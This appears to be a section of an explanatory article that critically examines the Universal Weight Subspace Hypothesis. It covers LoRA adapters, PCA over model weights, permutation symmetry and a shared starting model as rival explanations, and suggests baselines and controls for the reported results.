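Researchers can also compare the weights of models directly. If a layer has a million weights, each trained model's version of that layer is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The points for models trained on different tasks might lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions, made up of all combinations of a few directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, report such subspaces in more than 1,100 models. They propose that networks with the same architecture converge to the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their training data and starting weights. The evidence is much stronger for models that began as copies of one model than for models trained independently.

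### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, does this without changing the original weight matrix W. It adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

new weights = W + BA

Mistral-7B, an open language model, has matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Adapters take little compute to train, and people have published large collections of them. Kaushik and colleagues used 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, each for a different language task.

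They treat each layer, and each of the two factors, separately:

1. Take the 16 vectors that each adapter has for this factor.
2. Stack the vectors from all 500 adapters into a table of 8,000 rows.
3. Subtract the average of each column.
4. Compute the principal components of the rows.
5. Keep the first k directions and drop the rest.
6. Rebuild each vector as the average plus a weighted sum of the k directions. The weights in this sum are the vector's coefficients.

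For example, take three models with two weights each: X = (7, 17), Y = (12, 21) and Z = (11, 22). Their average is (10, 20), and they differ from it by (−3, −3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The leading direction is (1, 1), which accounts for 27/28, or 96%, of the squared differences. If the models are rebuilt from the average and this direction alone, X gets a coefficient of −3 and is recovered exactly. Y and Z both get 1.5, so both become (11.5, 21.5). The dropped 4% contained all the differences between Y and Z. Capturing a high share of the variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the models keep their separate abilities, so the rebuilt models have to be tested.

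### How well the rebuilt models work

In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer hold most of the variance. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar concentration in about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 Llama-3-8B models and eight Flan-T5 models. The table shows how some of the rebuilt models performed. "Unseen" means that the tested model was not used to find the directions.

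| Models | Test | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | Nine unseen language tasks, overlap with the reference answer (Rouge-L) | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers | Seen tasks, accuracy | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers | Unseen tasks, accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Adapters for an image generator | Ten unseen styles, match between image and description (CLIP score) | 19.73 | 19.83 |

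The vision transformers used 16 directions per layer, and the analysis left out their first and last layers. Each of the two averages covers only four or five models.

As a control, the researchers rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions, and performance dropped drastically. This control is weak because the leftover directions hold less variance, so they were bound to reproduce less of the weights.

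The adapters may also need more than 16 directions. Kaushik and colleagues report that the shared directions and all the coefficients together take up 19 times less memory than the 500 adapters. With 16 directions, they should take up about 140 times less, and a factor of 19 corresponds to more than 100 directions. The scores on the unseen tasks also suggest that more directions are needed. They rose from 55.8 when the directions were computed from 50 adapters to 66.1 with 150 and 71.9 with 250. Fifty adapters supply 800 vectors per factor, which should be plenty for finding 16 dominant directions, so the remaining improvement probably comes from many weaker ones. Still, even 100 directions would be a small fraction of the 4,096 available.

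### The common starting model

The models in each group in the table share a common ancestor. The 500 Mistral adapters modify the same frozen model. The list in the latest version of the paper describes the 500 vision transformers as fine-tuned copies of one published model, ViT-base, although the first version described them as randomly initialised. The "unseen" vision transformers come from the same list. Dozens of the GPT-2 models come from a single account, and their names differ only in a number and the software projects they refer to.

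Fine-tuning often changes weights very little. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight language models with the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Almost every weight matrix had changed, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated weights would be near 0. Four Qwen2.5 models that had been given much more training, on code or mathematics, still had similarities of 0.53 to 0.75 to their starting models.

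The average of hundreds of such models is therefore close to the model they started from. If the method averages each weight over the models, rebuilding a vision transformer restores most of the starting model before it uses any of the 16 directions. A simple baseline would use none of the directions and combine the middle layers of the starting model with the first and last layers of each fine-tuned model. If this baseline scored close to 94.1%, the shared directions would explain little of the result.

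The objection takes a different form for adapters, which contain only the change to the starting weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that one step of gradient descent on all of a task's data changes the weights by exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. After more steps, the change follows that gradient only approximately. The gradient depends on the starting model as well as the task, because each layer's gradient is a combination of the layer's inputs. If those inputs mostly vary along a few directions in one model, its adapters for many different tasks will tend to share those directions. Crisostomi's result is for ordinary fine-tuning, so it only suggests what happens with adapters.

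The shared subspace could also come from initialization. Training usually starts B at zero and A at random values. If all 500 runs started from the same random values, their A factors would share 16 directions before training. Comparing the adapters with their untrained versions would test this.

The two factors aren't unique either, since many pairs of B and A have the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes the factors as stored, and suggest repeating it on BA, which is what changes the model.

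### Why independently trained networks can use different directions

The arbitrary numbering of neurons, which makes it hard to match them between models, also affects comparisons of weights. Reordering neurons moves the numbers in the weight matrices without changing the network's output, a property called permutation symmetry. For a network with one hidden layer, Crisostomi's argument is:

W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

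Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons. The function φ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. Pᵀ then restores the original order. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orders, and the total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers.

Suppose half of a group of networks have incoming weights of (1, 5) for their two hidden neurons, and the other half have (5, 1). If the outgoing weights are swapped to match, all the networks compute the same function. A network with the average incoming weights, (3, 3), may compute a different function. The leading principal component of the incoming weights is (1, −1), which represents only the order of the neurons. Principal component analysis can therefore find a "shared direction" that has nothing to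 do with the task. In large networks, where many orders are possible, it can also miss a computation that all the networks share.

Wang measured how much the order of neurons and attention heads affects the similarity between models' weights. In one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP weights of the original and the instruction-following model had a similarity of about 1.000. Randomly reordering the original's 8,960 neurons lowered the similarity to 0.002, but left the block's output unchanged apart from rounding error. Reordering attention heads in three models also lowered the similarity, from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

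Fine-tuned models avoid this problem because they inherit the order of their neurons. Crisostomi gives this as one reason why people can often average such models successfully, while averaging independently trained ones usually requires matching their neurons first. A good test of the universal subspace would be to put the neurons of each of the 500 vision transformers in a different random order, which would not affect the model's accuracy, and run the analysis again. If the shared directions disappeared, they must have depended on the inherited order.

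### Networks trained from scratch

The latest version includes nine ResNet-50 image classifiers that started from different random weights. Their training data ranged from everyday objects to faces, house numbers and medical scans. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of these models using directions found with and without the weights of the model being rebuilt. The original models had an average accuracy of 81.00%.

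| Variance kept | Accuracy, own weights included | Accuracy, own weights excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.45% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

A common starting model can't explain these results, but the analysis also uses much smaller vectors. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and its filters are made of kernels, small grids of weights that each connect one input channel to one output channel. The researchers treated every kernel as a separate vector, so a 3×3 kernel has nine dimensions and the shared subspace lies within that nine-dimensional space.

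In the standard ResNet-50 design, 36 of the 52 layers analysed have 1×1 kernels. Each of these kernels is a single number, so one direction reproduces it exactly. Only the other 16 layers, which have about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels, can be compressed. At the 80% threshold, a model needs 2.10 million coefficients, or about 1.7 for each 3×3 kernel instead of nine.

The paper does not compare this with untrained networks. If the nine weights of a kernel were random and independent, each direction would hold about a ninth of the variance, so keeping 80% would take about eight directions. Trained kernels need far fewer, which is good evidence that they share spatial patterns, even across very different kinds of image.

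This analysis also avoids the problem of neuron order, because reordering the channels moves whole kernels without changing the numbers inside them. However, each model has its own coefficients, which determine which channels are connected and how strongly. The networks share a small set of spatial patterns, but the result does not show that they arrange those patterns into similar circuits.

The same limitation applies to the test on StyleGAN2, an image generator. Kaushik and colleagues used 20 models, some trained from scratch and a few fine-tuned, and again treated 3×3 kernels as vectors of nine numbers. They rebuilt nine of the 13 comparable layers, keeping 90% of the variance, and left the other layers unchanged. The average Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell only from 3.208 to 3.204. But the individual images did change. Their similarity to the originals was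 about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range.

The most relevant test of models trained from random weights uses 20 models, each of which learned to generate a single 3D shape. The analysis covers ordinary weight matrices rather than kernels. Rebuilding the models raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. The standard deviation rose from 0.007 to 0.080, so a few shapes probably came out very badly while others were nearly as accurate as before.

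The tested models also seem to have contributed to the directions, which makes the test easier. If each model's layer counts as one vector, the average and 19 directions can rebuild any 20 models exactly, even if they have nothing in common. The researchers kept enough directions to capture 95% of the variance, but without knowing how many that took, we can't tell whether the models share a lot or almost nothing. Leaving out the tested model, as they did for ResNet-50, would help show which is true.

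### What changed between versions

The first version claimed that networks converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". The latest version has more experiments on networks trained from scratch, but says only that many networks show the pattern and leaves separating the effects of individual factors to future work. However, one caption still refers to "proving" that universal subspaces exist.

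The theory is also more modest than the name of the hypothesis suggests. The main theorem assumes that the tasks come from a fixed distribution and that the functions that solve them have a few dominant directions in common. It then limits the error in estimating those directions:

error ≤ constant / √T + average error from learning the individual tasks

T is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve the first term. The theorem shows that researchers can find a common subspace if one exists, but not that one exists. It also concerns the functions that networks compute, while the experiments examine their weights. The latest version of the paper connects the two for networks whose outputs change linearly with their weights and whose training starts from the same point. These conditions are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

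Another theorem in the latest version covers two separately trained networks. It assumes that training picks out the main directions of each layer's inputs, and that if two networks have the same subspace in one layer, the inputs to their next layers vary in the same way. The second assumption can fail because of permutation symmetry. Two networks that differ only in the order of the neurons in their first hidden layer have the same subspace in that layer, but the next layer receives its inputs in a different order. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions need not hold for networks in general.

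The paper also suggests that each architecture has an ideal subspace, which the available models only approximate. It scores how suitable a collection of models is for finding that subspace, based on the number of models and statistics of their weights. The nine ResNet-50 models score very low, at 0.0183, so the paper treats their 77.91% as something like a lower bound. This is reasonable if more models would give better directions. But if every poor result is taken as a sign of poor models, it's hard to see what would count against the hypothesis.

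### A common basis with a few coefficients per task

If the result holds, the shared part of a group of models is a set of directions and the task-specific part is a set of coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues tested how useful this division is by fixing the directions and training only the coefficients for new tasks. This reduced the number of values to train in a vision transformer from 86 million to about 10,000. Its accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 92.8% for full training. On a set of flower photographs, it was 90.1% compared with 98.8%. Training only the last layer of the starting model would be a useful baseline, since pretrained models can often do well on new images with no other changes.

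The coefficients matter. In a comparison on eight image tasks, models rebuilt from shared directions kept an average of 83.5% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, while the best of six methods for merging models kept 68.0%. But according to the latest version of the paper, the merging methods produce one set of weights for all eight tasks, while the rebuilt models use different coefficients for each task. The advantage can't be credited to the shared directions alone.

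A shared subspace differs from a shared core of neurons or attention heads because every task can use all of the subspace's directions in different amounts, so no direction has to belong to one task. The adapted Mistral models also share a much larger part, the roughly seven billion original weights that every adapter leaves unchanged. The subspace describes what the adapters' additions to those weights have in common.

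It is also unclear whether all the tasks depend on the same directions. A direction can account for much of the variance because a minority of adapters use it heavily, while the others hardly use it. Removing one direction at a time from all 500 adapters and measuring the damage to each task would show which directions are part of a shared core.
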